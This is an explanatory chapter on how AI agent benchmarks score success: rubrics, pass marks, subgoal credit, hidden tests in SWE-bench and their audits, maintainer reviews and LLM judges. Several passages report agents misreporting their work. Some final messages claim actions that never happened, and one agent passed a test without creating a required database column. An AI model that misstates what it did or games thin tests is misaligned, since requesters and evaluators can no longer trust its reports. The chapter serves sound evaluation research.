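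A grading scheme can make rankings more stable without making them better. On a collection of Chinese queries with several possible meanings, judgments from two groups of assessors produced almost unrelated rankings of 12 systems (τ = 0.06) when only top grades counted. The model's gains raised τ to 0.27, and simple gains of 0, 1 and 2 raised it to 0.72. But the simple gains gave a middling result half the credit of a top one, even though the chance that another assessor would give it the top grade was only 0.04, compared with 0.29 for a result already graded top. Part of the agreement therefore came from rewarding middling results, which a user who wanted only top results would not care about.

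### Rubric points for everyday requests

Agent benchmarks now use grades too, usually with a rubric that lists the parts of a job and describes what earns each score. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has rubrics for 77 requests, such as comparing products, planning trips and finding a studio to rent, with an average of 7.6 success criteria per request. For the studio, one criterion is that the agent calculates the monthly cost correctly and keeps it under the limit. Any property that meets the criteria is acceptable, which avoids the problem of an answer key with only one answer.

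For each task, at least three curators agreed on the criteria and grouped them into components, 4.3 on average. They described what would earn a 1, a 3 and a 5 on each component and gave each one a weight. Scripts check things like arithmetic and file format, and an LLM compares the agent's claims with the web pages it cites. An LLM judge then uses those findings to score the components. The agent passes if its weighted average is at least 85%, or 4.25 out of 5, and no component scores below 3. The best two of 23 configurations of model and harness, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, passed 54.55% of tasks.

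Huang and colleagues say that their standard concerns observable properties of the work, not unexpressed preferences. But the curators also wrote criteria for needs that a user would reasonably expect an assistant to notice. For example, when someone asks for a quick look at the market before buying a cabin near Asheville to rent out, the agent should check whether local rules allow short-term rentals, since most buyers would surely want to know. Other unstated needs are less obvious, and missed needs of this kind accounted for more than a quarter of all deductions among the four strong configurations that Huang and colleagues examined.

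Two people who scored 72 components by hand agreed with the judge about as well as with each other (κ of 0.63 and 0.64). As in *AmbiBench*, the people checking the scores used the benchmark's own criteria, so their agreement doesn't validate those criteria.

### Moving the pass mark

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks. One is steady and often nearly completes a task, while the other is uneven and tends to do either very well or badly.

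| | Steady agent | Uneven agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks scoring 95% | 30 | 50 |
| Tasks scoring 82% | 50 | 5 |
| Tasks scoring 50% | 20 | 45 |
| Average score | 79.5% | 74.1% |
| Passes with a pass mark of 80% | 80 | 55 |
| Passes with a pass mark of 85% | 30 | 50 |

Changing only the pass mark turns the steady agent's 25-task lead into a 20-task deficit.

A milder reversal occurs in *EverydayBench*. Huang and colleagues recalculated the results with different pass marks, keeping the rule that no component may score below 3. These are the numbers of tasks, out of 77, that two OpenAI models passed in the Codex harness at high reasoning effort:

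| Pass mark | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 48 | 48 |
| 80% | 45 | 39 |
| 85% | 30 | 33 |
| 90% | 15 | 23 |
| 95% | 5 | 9 |

GPT-6 Sol had 15 tasks that passed at a threshold of 80% but not at 85%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had six. Suppose requesters would accept everything that passes at 85%, nothing that fails at 80%, and a share x of the tasks in between. GPT-6 Sol would then satisfy them on 30 + 15x tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 33 + 6x, so GPT-6 Sol is better if x is more than a third. Using the official pass mark amounts to assuming that x is zero, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol ahead.

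Builders could show requesters a sample of jobs from each score band, ask whether they would accept them, and replace the pass mark with the acceptance rates. This would apply the Predicted Relevance Model with a requester as the second assessor. They should calculate the rates separately for several agents, because requesters may be more willing to accept a job that scores 82% because of clumsy wording than one that scores the same because of a wrong price.

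Across the leaderboard's 19 configurations, the pass mark affected the order much less than it affected the scores. The rankings at 75%, 80% and 90% each had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.94 with the ranking at 85%. But the share of all runs that passed fell from 54% at a pass mark of 75% to 32% at 85% and 7% at 95%.

Average scores don't require a pass mark, but they can rank agents differently from pass rates. GPT-6 Sol in the Qwen Code harness ranked seventeenth by average score and eighth by pass rate, as one would expect of an agent with many good results and some very bad ones.

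### Counting subgoals

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for progress during a task. Its 305 computer tasks have an average of 9.2 subgoals each, and an agent must usually finish one subgoal before it can start the next. For every step in a set of agent trajectories, human annotators recorded which subgoal the step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. An LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, applies the same labels to new trajectories. It matched the human labels on whether each subgoal was eventually completed 94.1% of the time, close to the 95.6% for a second person.

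People agreed more about completion (κ = 0.94) than about progress (κ = 0.87). It is debatable, for example, whether someone who adds a feature to a program but introduces a bug has made progress. Both figures are high, but they apply to clear requests, because the annotation company removed tasks with unclear or underspecified goals.

The two ways of adding up the subgoals favour different models:

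| Model, at maximum effort | Tasks with every feasible subgoal completed | Feasible subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 91.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | 93.2% |

Claude Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.6 Luna in the first column is about one standard error if the results are independent, so it could easily be luck. Luna's lead in the second column is twice as large.

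The second column helps show how an agent fails. If an agent has a 97% chance of completing each of nine subgoals and stops at its first failure, it finishes 76% of tasks and completes 86% of subgoals. The results for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 are close to this pattern, but Luna's are not, which suggests that Luna tends to fail near the end or to miss one subgoal and still complete the later ones. A developer would want to know this and couldn't learn it from an all-or-nothing score.

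Another possible explanation is that the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, favored models from its own family. Wang and colleagues were reassured about its impartiality because it ranked itself below four other models on fully completed tasks. However, the three GPT-5.6 models took the top three places on the share of subgoals completed. They may have earned those places, but the ranking on fully completed tasks doesn't show that the judge scored subgoals impartially.

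Leaving out impossible subgoals has the same effect as normalizing DCG. An agent that does everything possible gets a full score. This is a fair way to judge the agent, but the requester may still get nothing useful.

### What half a job is worth

Partial credit helps people who are improving an agent see their progress. If the agent used to fail at the second of nine subgoals and now fails at the eighth, an all-or-nothing score stays at zero. Graded judgments can also make comparisons more precise. The Predicted Relevance Model reduced the standard error of one baseline system's score from 17% of the score to 11%.

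The value of a partial result to the requester depends on how the parts fit together. A market report with two of its three sections finished saves the requester most of the work. A trip with a flight out and a hotel but no flight home may be worth nothing, and is worse than nothing if the bookings are non-refundable. With equal weights, both jobs score 67%. A weighted average gives each part a fixed value regardless of the others, much as the Cranfield method treats each document's relevance as independent of the rest. The product in *OmniStepBench*'s contract instead treats the work as worthless if any part is missing. Neither fits every request, so builders would do better to choose a rule for each task.

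The minimum component score in *EverydayBench* is a compromise between the two. It rarely changes the verdict, because a low score on any heavily weighted component already brings the average below 85%. If a component has weight w and the others are perfect, scoring 1 on it lowers the average by 0.8w, so the minimum matters only when w is below about 19%. Without it, only five more of the 1,463 runs on the main leaderboard would have passed. But the minimum is most needed in those cases, because a component that the curators gave little weight may be essential to the requester.

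Weights can also decide which agent wins. Suppose two agents compare laptops for a buyer, and one gets 5 for accurate prices and 3 for explaining the trade-offs, while the other gets 3 and 5. The first agent wins by 4.2 to 3.8 if prices get 60% of the weight, and loses by the same margin if the explanation does. A buyer who has already narrowed the choice to two models probably wants the first agent, while one who knows little about laptops probably wants the second. Equal weights are also a guess about intent. In a list of subgoals, they can make opening the right program count as much as saving the finished file.

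Järvelin and Kekäläinen advised trying several sets of weights for document grades, from flat to steep. The same check works for agents and needs no new runs or judgments. If one agent scores at least as well as another on every component of every task, it cannot rank lower under any weights. If the order changes under weights that real requesters might have, the builders need to ask some requesters what matters to them before declaring a winner.

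## Tests and fixed rules as stand-ins for what the user wanted

Rubric writers at least write for the specific request. Most coding benchmarks instead grade agents with tests that programmers wrote, often years earlier, to check one change to one project. These tests take few resources to run and usually produce the same result every time, but the programmers never meant them to define every acceptable solution.

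### From an accepted fix to hidden tests

Open-source projects keep public lists of issues, which are bug reports and feature requests. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a pull request, a proposed code change that often includes new tests. The project's maintainers review it, may ask for revisions, and either merge it into the main code or reject it.

Each SWE-bench task comes from an issue and the pull request that resolved it. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes how SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark's best-known subset, was built. The builders collected pull requests from Python projects and kept merged ones that resolved an issue and changed at least one test file. Each also needed at least one test that failed before the merge and passed after it. Finally, software engineers removed tasks with underspecified issues or overly restrictive tests.

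The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. When it finishes, the grader runs two sets of tests on the edited code. The tests that used to fail should now pass, which counts as proof that the agent resolved the issue. The tests that passed both before and after the original fix should still pass, which suggests that nothing else broke. The agent passes the task only if every test in both sets passes.

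This procedure guarantees that the original fix passes and that doing nothing fails. Because the original is the only fix it checks, the tests may misjudge any other.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function accepted a setting called "copy" but ignored it, and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning with exact wording, including the version in which support for the setting will end. The developers chose that wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent can't see. An agent that made the setting work would fail the test, even though many users would have been happy with that fix.

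The person who filed this issue asked a question and hadn't settled on an outcome. They and the maintainers worked out what they wanted in the discussion that followed. The test checks for the outcome they reached, but the agent gets only the start of the conversation.

OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the original SWE-bench tasks for such problems. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI removed it if even one of them reported a serious problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified issues and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In all, the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from the remainder.

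### Good work rejected, bad work accepted

Overly strict tests enforce details that the request leaves open. One task in SWE-bench Verified is to make a diagram-drawing tool use Python's type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the issue. If a correct solution gives its function a different name, the import fails before any test runs.

Other tests check requirements that the request omits. For example, one pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues. The benchmark shows the agent only one of them but tests for all three. Models often fixed the issue they were shown but not the other two.

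Tests that check too little can also pass work that doesn't do what the user asked. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task for the music server Navidrome in which the agent must store the locations of album artwork in a new database column. The official test checks only that a scan of the music folders collects the name of an image file. GPT-5.6 Sol passed without creating the column, so the program had nowhere to store what it collected.

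A misleading prompt describes the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests, so an agent can pass only by departing from it.

Strict tests and unstated requirements lower a grader's sensitivity, and thin test coverage lowers its specificity. The fixed rules used to grade web agents, such as requiring a certain phrase in the final answer, can also reject successful runs or accept failed ones.

### OpenAI's two audits

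OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). The tests were too strict in 35.5% of the audited problems and checked unstated requirements in 18.8%, and another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

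The 82 faulty problems are 59.4% of those audited but 16.4% of the full 500. The true share of the full set may be higher because the audit left out the other 362 problems, but o3 solved those reliably, so tests that reject good work should be much rarer among them. *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide by Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark independently, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% for the whole set and now labels the benchmark "flawed".

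OpenAI's choice of problems also limited which faults it could find. It audited problems that a model kept failing, which are the ones likely to have overly strict tests. Models mostly pass problems with too little testing, so few of those would have entered the audit.

Some models passed the faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, has tests that require an "edit_only" parameter, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Such a test is more likely to pass correct work from a model that saw the solution in training than from one that didn't, so it can rank the worse of two agents higher.

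OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had built with larger tasks in more languages. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which was published on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. For this audit, an automated filter first checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Investigator agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

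The two reviews differed most on thin coverage. Engineers rated it the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent pipeline. The overall figures from both reviews are probably too low because neither examined the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

However, a model can still pass some broken tasks. The best model had already passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, about 587, but by the engineers' count only 482 were sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Thin coverage was the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so the model passed at least 36 despite some other fault, either by guessing well from the surrounding code or by remembering the solution. The score has errors in both directions, and the size of each is unknown.

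### Requirements that the prompt only implies

Yao and colleagues looked for the errors that OpenAI's first audit was likely to miss. They started from runs that had passed and asked whether each had done everything the prompt required. Their method, TestJack, uses a language-model agent to break the prompt into separate requirements and write new tests for any that the run may have missed. A new test counts only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it and a second agent, without using that solution, confirms that the prompt calls for the behaviour. If the run fails such a test, TestJack refutes the run.

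The reasoning behind the two conditions is simple to write down. Let T be the behaviour that the official tests check, P the behaviour that the prompt requires, and G everything that the reference solution does. Yao and colleagues assume that

T ⊆ P ⊆ G

An agent can pass the tests and still miss a requirement of the task that they don't check. New tests based only on the reference solution would also check behavior that the task doesn't require, so agents would fail for not copying the solution's arbitrary choices.

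| Benchmark | Passing runs | Refuted | Success score before | Success score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| All | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% |

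The last column doesn't estimate the true success rate, because TestJack examines only passing runs and so can lower a score but never raise it. It also assumes that T lies inside P, which rules out the strict tests and unstated requirements that OpenAI found. On SWE-bench Pro, some runs that had already failed presumably deserved to pass.

DeepSWE has one of the highest refutation rates even though its builders wrote the tasks and tests from scratch to avoid weak inherited tests. The size of its tasks may explain much of this. If an agent has an independent 2% chance of missing each requirement, it will miss at least one in about 10% of tasks with five requirements and about 45% of tasks with 30. TestJack can refute a run based on a single miss, so the rate partly measures how many requirements each task has.

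For ambiguous requests, the most useful part of the method is its treatment of requirements that the prompt doesn't state. A requirement is explicit if the audit can quote a clause that states it, and the audit refutes every run that misses it. An implicit requirement follows from the prompt only with background knowledge. For each implicit requirement, Yao and colleagues take the models with passing runs on the task and calculate ρ, the share of those models that usually skip the requirement. If ρ is at most one half, they treat the requirement as inferable and refute the runs that miss it. If ρ is above one half, they fault the prompt and don't refute runs for missing the requirement.

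A DeepSWE task for Textual, a library for building programs that run in a terminal, shows why a rule like this is necessary. The prompt asks for a flag that indicates whether a log window is "following the end". This could mean only that the window is at the last line, or also that it will scroll when new lines arrive. The two readings differ only when automatic scrolling is off, a case the prompt doesn't mention. The reference solution uses the second reading, but all 30 runs that Yao and colleagues examined used the first. By their rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks have at least one ambiguous requirement.

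The rule's weak point is that it uses language models as stand-ins for human readers. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may all misread a task the same way, or may notice a requirement and skip it because tests never reward untested behaviour. In both cases the rule excuses an error because it is common. The rule also requires comparing several models, but Yao and colleagues ran only one on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Answers from a few programmers would be better evidence of what a reader can infer.

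An audit's results can depend heavily on how the auditor handles implied requirements. Yao and colleagues also tried a variant that requires less work. It replays tests found on a few runs on all other runs of the same task, without reviewing each failure. This variant refuted 64.0% of DeepSWE's passing runs, and they attribute its disagreement with the full audit mainly to underspecified prompts. The same runs therefore score 45.7% on the official tests, 25.8% under the full audit and 16.5% under the replay variant.

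### Asking maintainers

More tests can reveal that a run missed part of the prompt, but they can't show whether anybody would accept the work. Counting real merges doesn't settle this either. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) examined 2,019 pull requests that developers made with the coding agent Claude Code and found that the developers had merged 95% of them themselves. When somebody else decides, acceptance depends partly on who submitted the work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an analysis of 659,501 pull requests in which ties to the project raised acceptance more than the presence of tests did.

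METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead asked four maintainers to review 296 patches (sets of proposed code edits) from agents as they would review any pull request. Two of them maintain scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. These projects account for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The hidden tests had passed 265 of the patches and failed 31.

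METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. This matters because respondents to a survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) were less willing to accept AI-generated changes without further explanation than human ones, even when both had passed automatic checks. The blinding was imperfect, since maintainers might recognise an old fix or a language model's style.

The maintainers could accept a patch or request changes. METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests and asked them not to object if a patch lacked its own tests. In the main analysis, a patch that failed the hidden tests counted as rejected. On average, the success score was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share of patches that maintainers would merge.

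### The human baseline

METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, but on average rated them 90% of the way to being mergeable, so most objections must have been about final details. Voorhees's secondary assessors disagreed with their colleagues to a similar extent.

These reviewers didn't approve all of the accepted human patches either, so METR divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68. An agent with a 34% merge rate, for example, gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The success scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the hidden tests. After this adjustment, the average gap is 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

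The two gaps together reveal the averages behind them. If t is the success score and m the raw merge rate, then

t − m = 34.9 and t − m/0.68 = 24.2

which gives a success score of about 58%, a raw merge rate of about 23% and an adjusted rate of about 33%. Among patches that passed the tests, maintainers would merge about 39% before the adjustment and 58% after it. METR's summary is that roughly half of the test-passing patches would not be merged.

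Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers accept 68% of acceptable patches and never accept a bad one. If they also accept one in ten bad patches, the share of test-passing patches that are acceptable falls from 58% to about 51%, and the gap grows. The 68% baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't include that uncertainty. A 95% interval for the baseline runs from about 55% to 81%. Across that range, the adjusted gap would be between 16 and 30 points, so it is much clearer that a gap exists than how large it is.

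METR's assumption that the tests never reject a mergeable patch works in the other direction. Maintainers reviewed the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. But METR hadn't chosen these patches at random, and OpenAI's audit found many more such errors among the hard problems. Even if the audit's 16.4% figure for faulty problems also applied to METR's sample, and the tests had rejected acceptable work from every agent on all of those problems, a gap of about 8 points would remain.

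### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers sorted their objections into three main kinds: the patch didn't fix the problem or contained bugs, it broke other code, or its code was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its test-passing patches had core functional faults. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was hardly better than 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its rejected patches had only quality problems where 3.7 Sonnet's had failed the tests. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

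This last difference may affect the ranking. METR converted both sets of verdicts into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at tasks of that length half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by hidden tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
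| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' judgments. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because SWE-bench tasks vary little in length, and I would not treat the exact order as established. But we would expect such a difference if hidden tests missed more of one model's typical faults than another's. METR also found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than success scores, though this result weakened when METR included only the best model at each time.

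The person who reported a bug usually wants it fixed without breaking anything else and may never read the code, so an objection to code quality may have little to do with what they wanted. The maintainers, who have to work with the code afterwards, are what Bailey and colleagues call silver judges, experts who didn't make the request. All 24.2 points count as a gap between score and intent if the requester is the project as a whole, but only some of them do if the requester is the user who reported the bug. TestJack refuted only 7.6% of passing SWE-bench Verified runs for violating the prompt, which hints that this share may be small, though those runs came from a newer model.

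The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer as a reviewer, so a strict reviewer could account for some of the variation.

METR does not claim that agents are unable to satisfy maintainers. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while the human patches had been reviewed and revised before their original merge. Better prompts might fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, on issues that were often years old. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from late 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

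### Later work on mergeable code

METR's study grew out of a smaller one, METR (2025), which compared tests with manual review on 18 issues. The most closely related work since then builds new benchmarks and doesn't repeat the comparison with fresh reviewers and newer agents.

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds 303 repair tasks around requirements from real code reviews. For example, a reviewer at the Python library Pydantic objected to a working feature because it changed a public interface that other programs relied on. Each task states the reviewer's requirement in writing and has one test for the repair and another for the requirement. Of 644 repairs that passed the first test, 221 (34%) failed the second. Because the requirement was part of the task, ambiguity does not explain these failures. The 34% figure also can't be generalized to ordinary issues, because He and colleagues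 kept only tasks in which a working repair could violate the requirement.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which maintainers wrote down in advance what they would require before merging a patch. It comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for projects they run and marked some criteria as blockers, which a patch must meet to pass. They also tried to write valid solutions that the criteria would wrongly reject, and an LLM can adapt the tests to harmless differences such as function names. Cognition reports an 81% improvement over earlier benchmarks, but describes it in one place as fewer false positives and in another as fewer misclassifications of any kind. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the public leaderboard has moved to version 2.0.

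FrontierCode improves on tests that fit one old fix by using criteria from someone who knows the project. But the criteria still reflect one person's intent, fixed in advance. One task asks for a helper function that prints every warning to the error stream. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the helper and wrote the rest to the error stream directly. The output is identical, but the patch fails a blocking criterion because a later change to the helper would affect only the first line. A maintainer has good reason to care about that, but a user who only wanted to see the warnings would have accepted the patch.

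## Language models as judges of success

A hidden test passes only the forms of success that its author anticipated. An LLM judge compares the agent's work with the request itself, so it can pass a correct fix that uses an unexpected function name, or a correct answer in unexpected words. But the judge must then interpret the request, and it usually has no more information than the agent had about which reading the requester meant.

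### What the judge sees

An LLM judge receives the request and some record of the agent's run, then returns a verdict, usually pass or fail, and often a short explanation. A long run can produce more than a hundred screenshots, so most judges receive only a selection.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of selecting what to show a judge of agents that use websites. One existing design shows the judge the agent's actions, its written reasoning and the final screen. Another has a language model summarise how the page changed at each step. The paper's own, simpler design shows the actions and reasoning with either the final screenshot or the final accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's buttons, links and labels.

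When a judge built on GPT-4o mini saw only the agent's actions and reasoning, it passed 73.9% of the successful runs, and 60.7% of the runs it passed were successes. Adding the screenshot raised those figures to only 78.3% and 64.5%, so the judge was relying mostly on the agent's own account.

A language model judge can be wrong about what an agent did even when the user's request is unambiguous. A user asked one agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent put Cocoa Puffs in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had purchased them. Another agent had to open the item in the second row and second column. It opened an item in the first row and described it as the right one, and the judge agreed.

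A judge also can't check what isn't in the record. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) use a judge that reads the conversation and the log of the agent's tool calls, then checks subgoals such as "Agent should enable Wifi" one at a time. They acknowledge that it can't verify a database change that the log doesn't show.

Judges also need a policy for agents that stop early. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a judge that grades the process and the outcome separately. If a website is down and the agent reports this clearly, the judge marks the outcome as a failure because the user didn't get what they wanted. But if the request is underspecified and the agent asks for the missing details, the judge marks the outcome as a success. The same question would usually lead to a failure in *AM-Bench*, where nobody answers. Both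 policies are defensible, but their scores are hard to compare.

### Strict rules and lenient judges

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 trajectories on five web benchmarks from agents built on four models. Six researchers with experience of web agents labelled the trajectories and discussed their disagreements until they reached a clear answer. A second annotator re-judged the GPT-4o agent's runs on WebArena and agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time.

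Researchers used the expert labels to check 12 LLM judges and the benchmarks' own fixed rules. In the table, precision is the share of runs the grader passed that the experts considered successful, and recall, or sensitivity, is the share of runs the experts considered successful that the grader passed.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' fixed rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 0.67 |
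| GPT-4o with the accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 1.19 |
| Earlier GPT-4o judge with the final screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.3 judge with summaries of page changes | 52.5% | 82.4% | 1.57 |

The last column shows how far each grader's success score is from the experts' success rate. Let TP be the number of successes that the grader passes, FP the failures it passes and FN the successes it fails. Then

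precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN)

so

recall / precision = (TP + FP) / (TP + FN)

The ratio is the number of runs the grader passed divided by the number that actually succeeded. The fixed rules therefore understate success by a third, and the GPT-4o judge in the second row overstates it by about a fifth. The earlier GPT-4o judge comes closest to the true rate because its false passes and false failures happen to nearly cancel. Its precision and recall are both lower than the newer judge's.

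The rules count many successes as failures because of harmless differences. For example, when a user asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, an agent replied with a sentence naming Acadia National Park. The rule required the name on its own, so it counted the answer as a failure.

These ratios are averages over all the agents. On WebArena, the graders' errors varied enough between agents to change the order:

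| Agent's model | Experts | Fixed rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The experts ranked GPT-4o second, but both automatic graders, the judge and the rules, ranked Qwen second. The judge overstated Qwen's success rate by 58% and the others' by 16% to 23%, while the rules barely understated Qwen's. The sample was only 78 tasks, and the judge put Qwen ahead of GPT-4o by just two. But the same reversal occurred on WorkArena++, a benchmark of office tasks. Experts put GPT-4o's success rate there at 18.4% and Qwen's at 13.8%, while the judge had Qwen ahead by 14.9% to 11.5% and the rules by 11.5% to 4.6%. The judge was GPT-4o, so a bias toward its own model can't explain the reversal.

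Wrong verdicts can also affect later agents, because developers use judges to select successful runs as training data. If a judge has 70% precision, 30% of the runs it selects are failures. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of judges for long computer tasks, also warns of the opposite error, in which the judge discards valid examples.

### The same judge on harder tasks

Precision measured on one benchmark doesn't carry over to another, because it depends on how often the agents succeed. Dividing the earlier formula for the success score by the true rate p gives

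score / p = s + (1 − c)(1 − p)/p

where s is sensitivity and c is specificity. As p falls, there are more failures for the judge to pass by mistake and fewer successes to compare them with, so the overstatement grows.

*VeriCUA* (2026) reports that a plain judge that reads screenshots wrongly passed 27.9% of failures on OSWorld and 24.8% on ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific tasks. Yet the judge's precision fell from 68.2% on OSWorld to 42.9% on ScienceBoard. The published rates imply that agents succeeded on about 44% of the OSWorld runs and 24% of the ScienceBoard runs. The judge therefore overstated the success rate by a relative 10% on OSWorld and 40% on ScienceBoard.

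*VeriCUA* introduces a verifier that inspects the application before writing its checks and can return no verdict. On OSWorld, its accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 73.4% for the plain judge. But with a recall of 71.3% and a precision of 80.3%, it understated success by 11%, which is about as much as the plain judge overstated it. This is partly because the verifier reached a verdict on only 78% of runs, and the score counts the rest as failures. When it did reach a verdict, it was right 88.7% of the time. Leaving runs undecided could be useful for ambiguous requests if a person then reviewed those runs.

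### WebJudge and its successors

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people judged each run, and a third settled any conflicts. Xue and colleagues also built WebJudge, which first lists the requirements in the request, then rates each screenshot's relevance to the task and keeps the useful ones, and finally decides whether the agent succeeded.

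WebJudge ignores the agent's final message, because these messages often describe things that didn't happen. An earlier judge that relied on them passed many failed runs. This may partly explain why developers had reported success rates near 90% on the older WebVoyager benchmark, while human evaluators judged that the best agent on Online-Mind2Web, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61.3% of tasks. The WebVoyager tasks were also easier. A simple agent that mostly used Google Search solved 51% of a sample of them.

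With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, WebJudge's verdicts matched human verdicts on 85.7% of runs, and its success rates differed from the human-judged rates by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The success rates are close despite the disagreements because errors in opposite directions cancel. For the agent SeeAct, the success rate was 30.0% by WebJudge's verdicts and 30.7% by human verdicts, a difference of two tasks. But the verdicts differed on about 44 of the 300 tasks, with 21 errors in the agent's favour and 23 against it.

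For other agents the errors didn't cancel. WebJudge gave Claude Computer Use 3.7 a score of 47.3% instead of 56.3%, and Operator 58.3% instead of 61.3%, which widened Operator's lead from 5 points to 11. With GPT-4o as the judge, the lead was 12.1 points because it scored Operator too high. Operator and both judges come from OpenAI. Xue and colleagues argue that self-preference is less of a concern when a judge mainly looks at website screenshots rather than model-written text. That is plausible, but these figures can't confirm it. They can't show favouritism either, because Operator also explores websites more and has much longer runs.

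WebJudge was stricter when Xue and colleagues ran it on the trajectories from Lù and colleagues. Its precision was 82.0%, well above the earlier judges', but its strictness brought its average error in success rates to 10.5 points, slightly worse than the fixed rules' 9.8. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a success rate of 33.3% on WebArena, compared with the experts' 55.1%. It still ranked the four WebArena agents in the same order as the experts did.

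Newer judges do better on Online-Mind2Web. *WebRetriever* (2026) describes one that also reads the requests a website sends as the agent uses it, which can show whether a search filter took effect. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it agreed with people on 97.0% of runs by three agents, compared with 84.7% to 87.2% for versions of WebJudge. The underlying model and the evidence both differed, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

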